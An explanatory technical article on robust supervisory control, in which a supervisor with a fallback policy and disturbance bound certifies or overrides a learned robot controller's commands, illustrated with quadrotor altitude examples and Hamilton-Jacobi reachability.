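# Robust supervisory control as a safety guarantee for learned controllers

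## The learned controller and its supervisor

Robust supervisory control is a method for operating a machine under a controller that nobody has proved safe. A controller is a rule, usually software, that turns measurements into commands many times a second, such as how hard to brake or how fast to spin a rotor. Engineers once wrote these rules by hand but now often train them by trial and error. A trained controller can perform very well, but its inner workings are hard to interpret, and a long record of good behaviour does not rule out a crash in new conditions.

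The method puts a second program, the supervisor, between the learned controller and the motors. The supervisor has an approximate model of the machine, a bound on the model's error, and a fallback policy, a control rule that keeps the machine safe for every error within the bound. It passes on a command from the learned controller only if it can show that the fallback would still work afterwards. Otherwise it substitutes its own command. This guarantees that the machine never enters a state its designers have ruled out, however badly the learned controller behaves, provided that the bound is right and the supervisor's sensors and computations are sound.

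### Learning to fly near the floor

Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues tried this on a quadrotor, a small four-rotor helicopter, in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017). The aircraft had to learn to alternate between hovering 1.5 metres and 0.1 metres above the floor. A separate on-board controller kept it steady sideways, so it only had to learn vertical motion.

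The aircraft's state consists of its altitude and vertical speed. A state is a set of variables that suffices to predict how a system will evolve. Altitude alone is not enough, because an aircraft at one metre may be hovering or falling fast. The action is the motor thrust, on a scale from 0 to 1. A control step consists of measuring the state, choosing an action and applying it. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, and the learned controller is a policy that a learning algorithm keeps adjusting to improve performance at the task. In this experiment, it was a simple policy, a set of weights on quantities such as the position error. The failure set contains the states that the aircraft must never enter, which here are those with an altitude below 0 metres (the floor) or above 2.8 metres (the ceiling).

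The supervisor also needs some way to predict what an action will do. Engineers write the prediction as

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, d_k),$$

where $x_k$ is the state at step $k$, $u_k$ the action, and $d_k$ the disturbance, which stands for everything that makes the real next state differ from the model's prediction. For the quadrotor the model is a point mass: gravity pulls it down at 9.8 m/s², thrust pushes it up in proportion to the command, and the disturbance is whatever acceleration remains unexplained. The experimenters measured the thrust constants by putting the vehicle on a scale and noting how much lighter it became as the motors sped up. They then assumed that the unexplained part never exceeds 1.5 m/s² in either direction, about 15 per cent of gravity. Their case for working with so crude a model is that a designer always has some knowledge of a machine's dynamics and hardly ever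 has perfect knowledge. Ignoring the partial knowledge would throw away the only basis for a guarantee.

The quadrotor started in mid-air with every weight in its learned controller at zero, so the controller commanded zero thrust and the craft fell. When it reached the edge of the region that the supervisor had computed as safe, the supervisor commanded full thrust, and the craft came to a hover a short distance above the floor. Control then switched back and forth between the supervisor and the learned controller for several seconds. At about 40 seconds, the quadrotor climbed towards its target under the learned controller. By 60 seconds it was roughly following the trajectory, and the supervisor intervened only during the fast descents. The quadrotor never hit the floor. This was one flight of a system with a two-number state, so it illustrates the mechanism but gives little evidence about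 how far it scales.

### Why a crash penalty proves nothing

The obvious alternative is to penalise crashes during training, but this does not guarantee that the controller will avoid them. In reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trial and error to raise a numerical score, the reward, and a designer can subtract points for every crash. Training normally optimises the average reward. Suppose each crash loses 1,000 points and skimming the floor gains one point per flight. A controller that skims, and crashes once in 2,000 flights, gains one point per flight and loses half a point on average, so training will favour skimming. Raising the penalty to a million points only lowers the break-even rate from one crash in 1,000 flights to one in a million.

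The mathematics of penalties bears this out. According to *CSPO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning under constraints, a smooth penalty typically gives the same answer as a true prohibition only when its weight goes to infinity. Certain penalties with a sharp corner achieve this at a finite weight, under extra conditions. Large weights, meanwhile, make training noisier and can leave the controller overly cautious. A driving experiment in *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (2020) ran into the practical side of this. It sampled 50 settings of the penalty weights at random, with penalties for changing lanes and for failing to keep right, and the resulting drivers either went fast and broke the rules often or broke few rules and were slow. (A separate safety constraint stayed on throughout, so the result concerns road manners, not collisions.)

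Even if a designer found the perfect weight for the penalty, the trained controller would still be an approximation fitted to the situations in its training, and small differences between training and deployment can disrupt neural-network policies. When training takes place on a physical machine, the controller also learns nothing from the penalty until the machine has crashed.

*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) sorts safety claims into three levels. At the lowest level, the method encourages the controller to respect a constraint, for example by penalizing violations. At the middle level, the constraint holds with a stated probability, and at the highest it always holds. The supervisor in robust supervisory control is designed to reach the highest level, provided that disturbances stay within the assumed bound.

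Testing cannot practically close the gap for rare failures. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) cite the commercial aviation standard, where "extremely improbable" means about one event in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 114,000 years to log that many. They also state that building safety into the reward through penalties does not guarantee safety in operation.

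### States that are already lost

A supervisor that only blocked commands that lead straight into the failure set would usually act too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but to stop in time it would have to brake at roughly 167 times the acceleration of gravity.

The quadrotor can get into the same situation, though less visibly. An object moving at speed $v$ that can decelerate at rate $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop. Suppose there is no disturbance and full thrust can slow the quadrotor's fall at 5 m/s² after counteracting gravity. If it is falling at 4 m/s, it needs 1.6 metres to stop. If it is only one metre above the floor, it will crash about a third of a second later even at full thrust, and no policy, learned or otherwise, can prevent it.

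A safe set lies entirely outside the failure set, and some policy can keep the system inside it for all future time. If that policy succeeds for every disturbance within the bound, the set is a robust safe set. The complement of the failure set, which control theorists call the constraint set, is not always a safe set, because it can include states from which no policy can prevent failure. For the falling quadrotor, considering only the floor, the safe states are those in which the altitude is at least $v^2/2a$. At lower altitudes, the quadrotor cannot stop before hitting the floor, even though it has not yet failed.

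Some safe set is nearly always easy to find. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2024), in *The Safety Filter*, note that a robot in a static room can avoid collisions by never moving. The hard part is computing a safe set large enough for the robot to do useful work.

Safety in this sense differs from stability, which has traditionally concerned control engineers more. A stable system stays close to a desired state or converges to it. A quadrotor that wanders forever between heights of 0.5 and 2 metres is safe but not stable. If its calculated path converges to a hover at 0.1 metres but first overshoots to 0.2 metres below the floor, the system is mathematically stable, but the real quadrotor would crash. Stability analysis can still help establish safety, because it often yields a region that the system provably never leaves. If that region contains no failure state, it is a safe set. Brunke and colleagues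 list stability guarantees among the safety constraints, while Hsu and colleagues treat stability and safety as separate.

### Three parts, and one control step

Hsu and colleagues reviewed a wide range of supervisors and found the same three parts in all of them. A monitor decides whether the proposed action is safe, and an intervention scheme determines what happens to the action if it is not. The third part is a fallback policy, which they argue every such supervisor relies on, even if its designers never wrote one down. More recent work, such as the tutorial *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), defines the supervisor by these same parts.

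The quadrotor is at an altitude of 1.0 metre, falling at 3 m/s. Each control step lasts a tenth of a second, and full thrust provides the same 5 m/s² of braking. The sensors deliver the state, and the learned controller, still untrained, proposes zero thrust. The monitor runs the model one step forward under that action and finds the craft at 0.65 metres, falling at almost 4 m/s. From there the fallback policy, which is full thrust, would need about 1.6 metres to stop. The monitor therefore rejects the proposal, and the intervention scheme sends full thrust to the motors instead. A tenth of a second later the craft is at 0.725 metres, falling at 2.5 m/s, and needs 0.625 metres to stop. The sensors deliver the new state, and the learned controller proposes its next action.

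The override was dependable because the monitor had not allowed any earlier action that would have left the fallback too little room. At 1.0 metre and 3 m/s, the fallback needed 0.9 metres, so it still worked with 0.1 metres to spare. Each check ensures that the fallback will also work at the next step, so a supervisor that starts from a state where the fallback works can keep it available indefinitely.

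The disturbance makes the check stricter. With a bound of 1.5 m/s², only 3.5 m/s² of braking is guaranteed, and stopping a fall at 3 m/s then takes almost 1.3 metres. The supervisor would have had to override the controller earlier, when there still appeared to be plenty of room.

Designs differ in how they implement the three components. Some monitors check a safe set computed in advance, while others simulate the fallback at every step. Some intervention schemes switch to the fallback, as in the example, and others use the permitted action closest to the proposed one.

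None of the three parts uses any information about how the learned controller works. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) therefore states the guarantee for every task policy, provided that the monitor is valid and the system starts in a state the monitor has certified. Engineers can retrain the learned controller daily without verifying the supervisor again. The controller may even be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona, and the F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. As Hobbs and colleagues recount, the aircraft's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Its monitor compares the projected path of that one recovery manoeuvre with a terrain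 map and uses no information about the pilot's state of mind.

Hobbs and colleagues do not regard a supervisor as a substitute for some confidence in the controller. The supervisor also depends heavily on its inputs. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes the same division of labour for robots, in which a learned policy proposes actions and an independent mechanism authorises them. It notes that correct optimisation alone does not supply fresh estimates of the state, justified bounds on their uncertainty, corrective actions that the machine can carry out, or a fallback for when the optimisation fails.

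### Where the idea came from

Several fields arrived at this scheme more or less separately. Software engineers developed the Simplex architecture, in which a simple verified controller stands by to replace a complex unverified one. Reachability analysis, the study of which states a system can reach or avoid, goes back to Rufus Isaacs's work on pursuit games at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 60s. Safety analysis treats the controller as the evader in such a game and the disturbance as a pursuer trying to drive the system into the failure set. Predictive control contributed the method of planning a short stretch ahead at every step and applying only the first action. Its robust versions leave enough margin around the plan to absorb any disturbance within a bound, and one later variant uses a learned model for performance and a separate, fixed one for the constraints.

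Because the fields grew up apart, they use different names for the same parts. Hobbs and colleagues devote a whole sidebar to the aliases and remark that people have repeatedly reinvented the approach. Three of the works above already need a dictionary between them:

| Part | Fisac and colleagues | Hobbs and colleagues | Hsu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller | learning-based controller | primary controller | task policy |
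| Supervisor | least-restrictive supervisory control law | run-time assurance mechanism | safety filter |
| Fallback policy | optimal safe policy | backup controller | fallback policy |
| Complement of the failure set | constraint set | constraint set, allowable set | constraint set |
| Largest safe set | safe set, discriminating kernel | viability kernel | maximal safe set |

In reinforcement learning, the supervisor is usually called a shield. The term "baseline controller" is ambiguous because some authors use it for the fallback, while the sidebar lists it as a name for the primary controller, which the fallback is meant to replace.

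## Bounded disturbances and the approximate model

The prediction $x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, d_k)$ can support a guarantee only if the disturbance $d_k$ is bounded. The designer therefore chooses a set $\mathcal{D}$, the disturbance bound, and assumes that $d_k$ lies in it at every step. For the quadrotor, $\mathcal{D}$ was the range ±1.5 m/s².

### One term for every error

Suppose that in the model, full thrust gives the quadrotor 14.8 m/s² of lift, enough to cancel gravity and leave the 5 m/s² of braking used earlier. The motors have worn and deliver 4 per cent less, a shortfall of about 0.6 m/s². A misread scale accounts for another 0.15 and a downdraught for 0.5. The craft then brakes at 3.75 m/s² instead of 5, so $d$ is −1.25. The supervisor does not need separate figures for wear, wind and bad measurement, as long as the total error stays within 1.5.

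Hsu and colleagues point out that a single correct function may not exist, since a machine can respond differently to the same action in the same state. The disturbance covers this variation as well. They also use it to represent sensor errors, although most of the literature assumes that the supervisor knows the state exactly.

For linear models the bookkeeping is explicit. Bujarbaruah, Rosolia and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Robust MPC for Linear Systems with Parametric and Additive Uncertainty*, consider a system $x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k + w_k$, where $w_k$ is an outside disturbance and the designer has only estimates of the matrices $A$ and $B$. If the estimates are off by $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$, the gap between the real next state and the predicted one is

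$$d_k = \Delta_A x_k + \Delta_B u_k + w_k.$$

Even a fixed error in the model produces a disturbance that changes with the state and the action. To get a constant bound, the designer uses the largest state and action that the constraints allow.

This is simple, but *Safely Learning to Control the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2018) points out that the bound gets larger as the permitted range grows. A designer who allows the quadrotor to fly faster must then assume a larger disturbance even while it hovers. Bujarbaruah's group accepts the constant bound for planning ahead but uses the exact error description for the terminal set, the small safe region where each plan must end. In their simulated example, this approach ran up to 15 times faster than a more elaborate method and still worked from about 98 per cent of the starting states that method could handle.

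The alternative is a bound $\mathcal{D}(x)$ that varies with the state. Air flows differently near the floor, so a quadrotor might need a wide bound at 0.1 metres and a narrow one at 1.5 metres. Fisac and colleagues allow this, and in later flights they learned the bound from data. Their mathematics requires that the bound not change abruptly between nearby states. In the simplest case, the designer writes $d = b(x)\,s$, where $b(x)$ is the width of the bound at state $x$ and $s$ can be anything between −1 and 1. The known function $f$ then includes the variation, and the unknown $s$ has a constant bound, so the standard methods apply.

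### Every disturbance, or nearly every one

The robust requirement is that the state never enters the failure set $\mathcal{F}$, whatever disturbances occur within the bound:

$$x_k \notin \mathcal{F} \quad \text{for all } k \ge 0 \text{ and all } d_0, d_1, \ldots \in \mathcal{D}.$$

The probabilistic requirement replaces the bound with a probability distribution over disturbances and tolerates a failure probability of $\delta$:

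$$P\big(x_k \notin \mathcal{F} \text{ for all } k \ge 0\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

According to Hsu and colleagues, the two coincide when $\delta$ is zero and the distribution allows exactly the disturbances in $\mathcal{D}$. If $\delta$ is greater than zero, the machine may fail even if every modelling assumption holds.

A system can meet the probabilistic requirement even if it fails every time a particular rare event occurs. Suppose $\delta$ is one in 1,000 trips, and a self-driving car hits every pedestrian who steps out from behind a lorry at dusk, which happens on one trip in 2,000. The car still meets the requirement. Hsu's review connects this kind of "statistically safe" system to regulatory investigations of some automated cars. It recommends probabilistic guarantees where uncertainty is high and the stakes are limited, as with a robot vacuum cleaner. Under the robust requirement,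 a car that hits these pedestrians fails however rare they are, provided the designer included them in $\mathcal{D}$.

The time span matters too, because some methods limit the failure probability only at each step. At ten steps per second, an independent one-in-a-million chance of failure per step gives about a 3.5 per cent chance of at least one failure in an hour and more than 50 per cent in 20 hours.

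Engineers often model noise with a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve, which has no largest value. Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, note that under unbounded noise a system eventually leaves any bounded set with probability 1, since a large enough shock comes sooner or later. They therefore limit the probability of leaving the safe region within $K$ steps. Their theorem uses a score $h(x)$ that is never above $M$ and is negative only outside the safe region. If the expected score at the next step is always at least $\alpha$ times the current one, for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, then in the simplest case

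$$P(\text{exit within } K \text{ steps}) \le 1 - \frac{h(x_0)}{M}\,\alpha^K.$$

With $\alpha = 0.999$ and the best possible start, this limit is 9.5 per cent after 100 steps and 63 per cent after 1,000. The true probability may be much lower, but the guarantee weakens as the mission gets longer.

A designer can also combine the two views. *A model predictive control framework with robust stability guarantees under unbounded disturbances* (2022) strictly enforces the constraints for disturbances within a bound the user picks, and relaxes one condition of the planning problem to handle outliers beyond it.

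### A model that nothing can refute

Any recorded history of a machine is consistent with some model and some disturbance bound. Hsu and colleagues give the extreme example $f(x, u, d) = d$, with $\mathcal{D}$ equal to the whole state space. Under this model, the next state is $d$, which can be any state, so no observation could contradict the model.

This model is also useless to a supervisor. The action has no effect in it, so all policies are equally good. Because $\mathcal{D}$ includes the failure states, the worst case is a crash at the next step, so no robust safe set exists. A useful model has to account for enough of the machine's motion that the remainder fits within a bound the fallback can overcome. At the opposite extreme, a bound that contains only zero would give the largest safe set, but the first real flight would violate that bound.

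### Errors that grow with the action

The worn motors lose 4 per cent of whatever thrust the supervisor commands, so their error is largest at full thrust, which is the fallback policy. To simplify the exposition, Fisac and colleagues assume that the effect of the disturbance does not depend on the action, and state that their results carry over if it does. A designer can represent the dependence directly with a bound $\mathcal{D}(x, u)$.

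In *Robust Model Predictive Control for Linear Systems*, Malyuta, Açıkmeşe and Cacan (2019) used an error bound that varies with the command for a simulated satellite holding its position relative to another in low Earth orbit. Every 100 seconds, the thrusters can change its velocity by up to 2 mm/s along each axis. The thruster error is at most 1 µm/s plus about 1.75 per cent of the command, so a correction of 0.1 mm/s has an error of at most 2.7 µm/s. A constant bound must cover the largest command, about 3.5 mm/s with all three axes combined, so it is roughly 61 µm/s, more than 20 times as large.

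The satellite started at a corner of its permitted region. A planner that ignored all uncertainty briefly left the region, while one with constant bounds stayed inside but moved away from the edge faster than necessary. The planner with varying bounds stayed inside without this excess caution. It could also plan four steps ahead when the permitted position error was halved to 5 cm, whereas the planner with constant bounds could plan only two. Fuel use over 2,000 simulations did not differ significantly among the three.

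Bounds that vary with the state complicate planning, because the size of a future disturbance depends on the future state, which depends on earlier disturbances. Malyuta's planner computes later errors from the states predicted without disturbances, so it can underestimate them. The paper argues that the planner remains robust because it applies only the first action, for which the state is known, and then plans again. *A computationally efficient robust model predictive control framework for uncertain nonlinear systems* (2019) instead requires a bound that holds throughout a neighbourhood of each planned state.

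### A gust too strong to resist for ever

Suppose a gust pushes the quadrotor down at 8 m/s² for a tenth of a second. A bound on the size of the disturbance has to include this value, so it allows a push of that strength at every step forever. Full thrust provides only 5 m/s² of braking, so in the worst case the quadrotor falls to the floor from any height, and there is no robust safe set. But the actual gust is almost harmless, because a hovering quadrotor that applies full thrust at once sinks by only about 2.4 centimetres.

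*Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (Fikri, 2026) assumes a limit on how fast the disturbance can change and estimates its current value online, which suits slow drift better than sudden gusts. *Reachability Analysis Using Dissipation Inequalities for Uncertain Nonlinear Systems* (Yin, Packard and colleagues, 2018) allows for disturbances with limited total energy and applies its method to a seven-state model of an F-18 aircraft.

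So, Yu and Fan (2026), in *LEAP-CBF*, turn the idea of a limited total into a supervisor. Their least-effort adversarial potential, or LEAP, is the smallest total effort with which a disturbance could make the fallback policy fail:

$$J(x_0) = \inf_{d(\cdot)} \int_0^T \ell(d_t)\, dt.$$

Here $\ell$ is the effort per second, which is zero when there is no disturbance, and $T$ is the moment when the system under the fallback policy first enters the failure set. The infimum covers only disturbances that cause a failure. $J$ is zero inside the failure set and infinite where no disturbance can cause a failure.

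For the quadrotor, we define effort as the size of the disturbance multiplied by its duration, and consider only crashes into the floor. A single sharp push at the start causes a crash with the least effort. At altitude $z$ and falling speed $v$, with braking deceleration $a$, the LEAP value is $J = \sqrt{2az} - v$. A craft at one metre falling at 2 m/s has a LEAP value of 1.16 m/s, and one falling at 3 m/s has 0.16 m/s. The gust has an effort of 0.8 m/s, so the slower craft survives it and the faster one hits the floor.

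The supervisor is designed for disturbances whose total effort stays below some budget $B$. It lets the learned controller act while $J$ is above $B$ and uses the fallback otherwise. If $J$ is finite and continuous, a system that starts with $J \ge B$ never fails under any such disturbance. If it did fail, $J would have fallen from at least $B$ to zero, so there would be a last moment when it equalled $B$. From then on the fallback would be in control, and by the definition of $J$ the disturbance would need an effort of at least $B$ to cause the failure. This contradicts the assumption that the total effort stays below $B$.

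Even a weak disturbance can use up the budget if it is steady. A breeze of 0.1 m/s² is trivial for the quadrotor, but it uses up a budget of 0.8 m/s in eight seconds. However, the proof counts only the effort after the last moment when $J$ equalled $B$. Many small gusts can therefore add up to more than $B$ over a long flight without causing a failure, as long as the total during any single stretch under the fallback stays below $B$. A second version of the supervisor keeps $J$ above the remaining budget and does not need to switch to the fallback, but it must measure the effort as it accumulates.

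In simulation, So and colleagues compared LEAP with other supervisors, including ones that assume a bound on the disturbance's size. In one task, a robot with a top speed of 0.6 m/s crossed a crowd of five agents moving at 0.9 m/s, and an adversary could briefly push the agents towards the robot. Small bounds gave too little protection and large ones restricted the robot's movement too much, while LEAP achieved a better combination of safety and completed crossings than any bound they tried. LEAP also did best when six robots with delayed actuators swapped places, although its training had included no delay. In a hardware test, a four-legged robot walked between waypoints while a small drone kept turning unpredictably towards it, and LEAP had the highest safety rate and the best progress.

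These experiments are evidence that effort is a useful measure of danger in practice, but they do not confirm the theorem. $J$ is hard to compute for all but simple systems, so the experiments used an approximation trained by reinforcement learning, and the paper acknowledges that the guarantee does not automatically extend to it. An actuator delay also persists throughout a run, so it may not stay within a fixed budget.

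### The conditions of a guarantee

A disturbance bound specifies the conditions under which a guarantee applies. Engineers of self-driving cars use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions under which a system must work correctly and safely, such as certain roads, weather or times of day. Hsu and colleagues extend the term to robots in general and include the assumed disturbance bound or probability distribution in its definition.

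A guarantee means only that a specified kind of failure will not happen under specified conditions. This is also their answer to the common objection that anyone who seeks rigorous guarantees is promising absolute safety, which is impossible. The quadrotor is guaranteed not to hit the floor or ceiling while the unexplained acceleration stays within the bound, but the guarantee does not cover other failures, such as a battery fire.

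The answer is correct, but the designer still has to find out when the conditions hold. An operator can see whether it is raining but not whether the unexplained acceleration is below 2 m/s². Fisac and colleagues assumed that limit for a lighter quadrotor, then switched on a fan near the floor. Without a check on whether the model still held, the quadrotor repeatedly hit the ground. The fan blew mostly sideways, but it disturbed the vertical motion because the on-board controller used some of the motors' capacity to keep the craft level and in place. A designer who had ruled out only vertical draughts would have missed this effect.

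## The robust safe set and the fallback policy

Given a model and a disturbance bound, the designer can calculate which states the machine can stay safe from and what it must do in each. For small systems, a single calculation gives the best possible answer to both questions. Beyond about six state variables, this requires too much computation, and designers must accept a smaller safe set or a weaker proof.

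### A set the machine never has to leave

A set $\Omega$ of states is robustly controlled-invariant if there is a policy $\pi$ such that

$$f(x, \pi(x), d) \in \Omega \quad \text{for every } x \in \Omega \text{ and every } d \in \mathcal{D}.$$

From any state $x$ in $\Omega$, the action $\pi(x)$ leads to a state in $\Omega$. The same action has to do this for every disturbance within the bound, because the policy depends only on the state. If $\Omega$ also contains no failure state, it is a robust safe set, and $\pi$ can serve as the fallback policy.

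Suppose the system starts in $\Omega$ and the fallback policy is always in control. Each action taken from a state in $\Omega$ leaves the system in $\Omega$, so the system stays there forever. Since $\Omega$ contains no failure state, the system never fails.

At each step, the learned controller proposes an action $u$. The supervisor applies $u$ if $f(x, u, d)$ lies in $\Omega$ for every $d$ in $\mathcal{D}$, and otherwise applies $\pi(x)$. In both cases the next state is in $\Omega$, so the same argument applies at the next step.

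Hsu and colleagues prove a more general version that doesn't require writing down $\Omega$ explicitly. The monitor may reject harmless actions, but it must approve an action only if the fallback policy can keep the system safe afterwards. They also point out that the fallback policy may never run, since the supervisor only has to preserve the option of using it.

A system usually has many robust safe sets. Their union is also a robust safe set, because from any state in it, the system can follow the policy of a member set containing that state. This union is therefore the largest robust safe set, called the maximal robust safe set. Outside it, every policy fails for some sequence of disturbances within the bound. A crash is not certain there, because the actual disturbances may be milder than the worst case.

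A supervisor that uses the maximal set overrides only those actions that could take the system out of it. Hsu's review shows that the best learned controller under such a supervisor performs as well as the best controller of any kind that meets the robust requirement. Separating safety from performance therefore doesn't reduce the best achievable performance in principle, but nobody can compute this supervisor for most useful robots.

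### The stopping height

For a descending quadrotor, the maximal set follows from school physics. Take a craft with slightly stronger motors than before, so that full thrust cancels gravity and leaves $a = 6$ m/s² of braking. The disturbance can push it up or down by at most $\delta$. In the worst case the push is always downward, the craft brakes at $a - \delta$, and a descent at speed $v$ is safe only from a height of at least

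$$\frac{v^2}{2(a - \delta)}.$$

At these heights or above, full thrust is a valid fallback. If the disturbance always pushes down as hard as it can, a craft that starts exactly at the stopping height comes to rest at floor level, and any milder disturbance leaves room to spare. Below the stopping height no policy can guarantee anything, because none can brake harder than full thrust. For a descent at 3 m/s:

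| Disturbance bound δ (m/s²) | Guaranteed braking (m/s²) | Stopping height (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

Each additional 1.5 m/s² of assumed disturbance adds more to the required height than the previous one. The height in the last row rules out a 3 m/s descent anywhere in a room with a 2.8-metre ceiling. When $\delta$ reaches $a$, full thrust only just cancels the worst push, so the craft can hold a hover but no descent is certifiable at any height. If $\delta$ exceeds $a$, there is no robust safe set.

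The ceiling limits climbing in a similar way. To stop a climb, the craft cuts its motors, and gravity slows it by at least $9.8 - \delta$. With $\delta = 1.5$, a climb at 3 m/s needs only 0.54 metres of clearance. The fallback policy for the whole room is therefore full thrust near the floor and no thrust near the ceiling.

### A game against the disturbance

For most machines, the worst disturbance and the best response to it are much harder to guess. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a general method that computes both by solving the pursuit game between the controller and the disturbance.

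In some applications the opponent is real. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a tutorial on the method, uses the example of two aircraft that must stay at least five miles apart. One aircraft is the controller, and the other's steering counts as the disturbance.

The game gives the disturbance an advantage by letting it depend on the action the controller has just chosen. Bansal and colleagues explain that some possible disturbance is the worst one for that action, and the guarantee has to cover it. This applies even to wind, which does not react to motor commands, so the assumption is less pessimistic than it may look.

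The worst case can depend on whether the action or the disturbance is chosen first. Suppose each can be +1 or −1, and the system moves by their product. If the disturbance is chosen second, it can always have the opposite sign to the action, so the worst case is a move of −1 at every step. If the controller could see the disturbance first, it would match the sign and always move the system by +1. A supervisor has to commit to an action without knowing the disturbance, so its guarantee is valid only if it assumes the disturbance is chosen second. Fisac and colleagues note that the order makes no difference in their continuous-time model of the quadrotor, where thrust and disturbance add.

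So far the game has only two outcomes, failure or no failure, which gives a computer little to optimise. Isaacs called this a game of kind and showed how to turn it into a game of degree, which has a numerical score. In a pursuit game, the score is the closest the pursuer ever gets to the evader. The evader maximises this distance and the pursuer minimises it. If the resulting distance is below the capture radius, the pursuer wins the original game. Strategies that are optimal for the score are also optimal for capture and escape.

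### The recursion

The score needs a margin function $g(x)$, which is negative in the failure set and non-negative elsewhere. A common choice is the distance to the failure set, counted as negative inside it. For the quadrotor, $g$ is the distance to the floor or the ceiling, whichever is closer. The value $V_k(x)$ is the smallest margin that occurs between step $k$ and a final step $H$, if the controller does its best and the disturbance does its worst. It satisfies

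$$V_k(x) = \min\Big\{\, g(x),\; \max_{u} \min_{d \in \mathcal{D}} V_{k+1}\big(f(x, u, d)\big) \Big\}, \qquad V_H(x) = g(x).$$

The computation starts at the final step, where the value is the current margin because no future remains, and works backwards. For each state and each action $u$, the inner minimum gives the value of the next state under the worst disturbance. The maximum then gives the value for the action whose worst case is best. The outer minimum takes the smaller of this future value and the current margin, because a system in the failure set has failed even if it could leave again.

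A quadrotor is at 0.9 metres and falling at 3 m/s, with $a = 6$ and $\delta = 1.5$. Only the floor matters here, so $g$ is the altitude. The best action is always full thrust, the worst disturbance is a full downward push, and each step lasts 0.2 seconds. With no steps left, the value is 0.90 metres. With one step left it is 0.39, with two it is 0.06, and with three or more it is −0.09.

In this example, a designer who stopped the recursion after two steps would classify the state as safe, although the craft crashes on the third. Values can only fall as the horizon gets longer, so stopping too early gives a safe set that is too large. Hsu and colleagues report that the values typically settle after finitely many steps.

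The outer minimum also matters because the equations of motion do not include the floor. After 1.2 seconds of full thrust, they put the craft back at 0.54 metres. A recursion without $g(x)$ would check only this final altitude and could miss the crash.

The calculated path reaches its lowest point, −0.10 metres, between two steps. A craft that started at 0.995 metres would have a positive altitude at every step and still touch the floor in between. Hsu's review warns that anyone who works in discrete steps must also check safety between them.

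Once the values have settled to a function $V(x)$ that no longer depends on $k$, the designer can read off the maximal robust safe set and a fallback policy:

$$\Omega^* = \{x : V(x) \ge 0\}, \qquad \pi^*(x) = \arg\max_u \min_{d \in \mathcal{D}} V\big(f(x, u, d)\big).$$

The supervisor passes an action $u$ if $V(f(x, u, d))$ is non-negative for every disturbance within the bound, and otherwise applies $\pi^*(x)$.

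Suppose the same craft is at 1.5 metres, again falling at 3 m/s, and the supervisor checks it every tenth of a second. Its stopping height is 1.0 metre, so the state is in $\Omega^*$. If the learned controller proposes zero thrust, the supervisor rejects it, because the craft could be falling at 4.13 m/s by the next check and the action is safe only from 2.25 metres or higher. If the controller proposes just enough thrust to cancel gravity, the supervisor accepts it, because that action is safe from 1.41 metres or higher.

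In continuous time, the recursion becomes a partial differential equation, or more exactly a variational inequality, named after Hamilton, Jacobi and Isaacs:

$$\min\Big\{ g(x) - V(x,t),\; \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_u \min_{d \in \mathcal{D}} \nabla V \cdot f(x, u, d) \Big\} = 0.$$

Here $f$ gives the rate of change of the state instead of the next state. For a quadrotor falling from altitude $z$, the settled solution is

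$$V = z - \frac{v^2}{2(a-\delta)},$$

the altitude minus the stopping height. Under full thrust and the worst disturbance, the altitude falls at rate $v$ and the stopping height shrinks at the same rate, so $V$ stays constant until the craft comes to rest. If the disturbance is milder, $V$ rises.

### More than a yes or no

The value function also gives a family of smaller safe sets. Fisac and colleagues prove that for any $\alpha \ge 0$, the set of states with $V(x) \ge \alpha$ is a robust safe set. With $\alpha = 0.3$, a quadrotor descending at 3 m/s has to stay above 1.3 metres instead of 1.0, and it never gets closer than 30 centimetres to the floor.

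Fisac's group uses this to weaken the usual assumption that the disturbance bound is right everywhere. A continuously moving system can leave a set only by crossing its boundary, so the bound only has to be right on that boundary, provided the fallback policy acts there. If the air close to the floor is rougher than the designer assumed, the quadrotor is still safe as long as the bound holds wherever $V = 0.3$, but it then has to give up its task of hovering at 0.1 metres. The designer also needs some evidence about which of these boundaries the bound holds on.

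### The cost of each extra variable

A computer usually stores $V$ as a table with one entry for each point on a grid of states. With 100 grid points per variable, a system with $n$ variables needs $100^n$ entries. A system with two variables, such as altitude and vertical speed, needs 10,000 entries. Six variables need a trillion, or about four terabytes at four bytes per entry, and the recursion has to update all of them at every step. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six continuous state variables, which is too few for many robots, since one common model of a quadrotor near hover has ten.

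Faster hardware has shortened the computation for problems below this limit. In Fisac's flights, fitting a new disturbance bound and recomputing the two-variable safe set took about two seconds. *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) describes a solver for graphics processors that handles a pursuit game with three variables in 9 milliseconds. A game with four variables and 31 grid points per variable, almost a million cells, takes 16 milliseconds. Weekly and Bayen report that in earlier work each case typically took minutes to hours to compute, and the result was then used as a fixed table.

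At these speeds, a robot can recompute its safe set whenever the disturbance bound or the obstacles change. But computation time still grows exponentially with the number of variables. At the same speed per cell, a grid with 31 points per variable would take about 15 seconds with six variables, four hours with eight and more than five months with ten. The actual times would be longer, because each cell also needs more work as variables are added.

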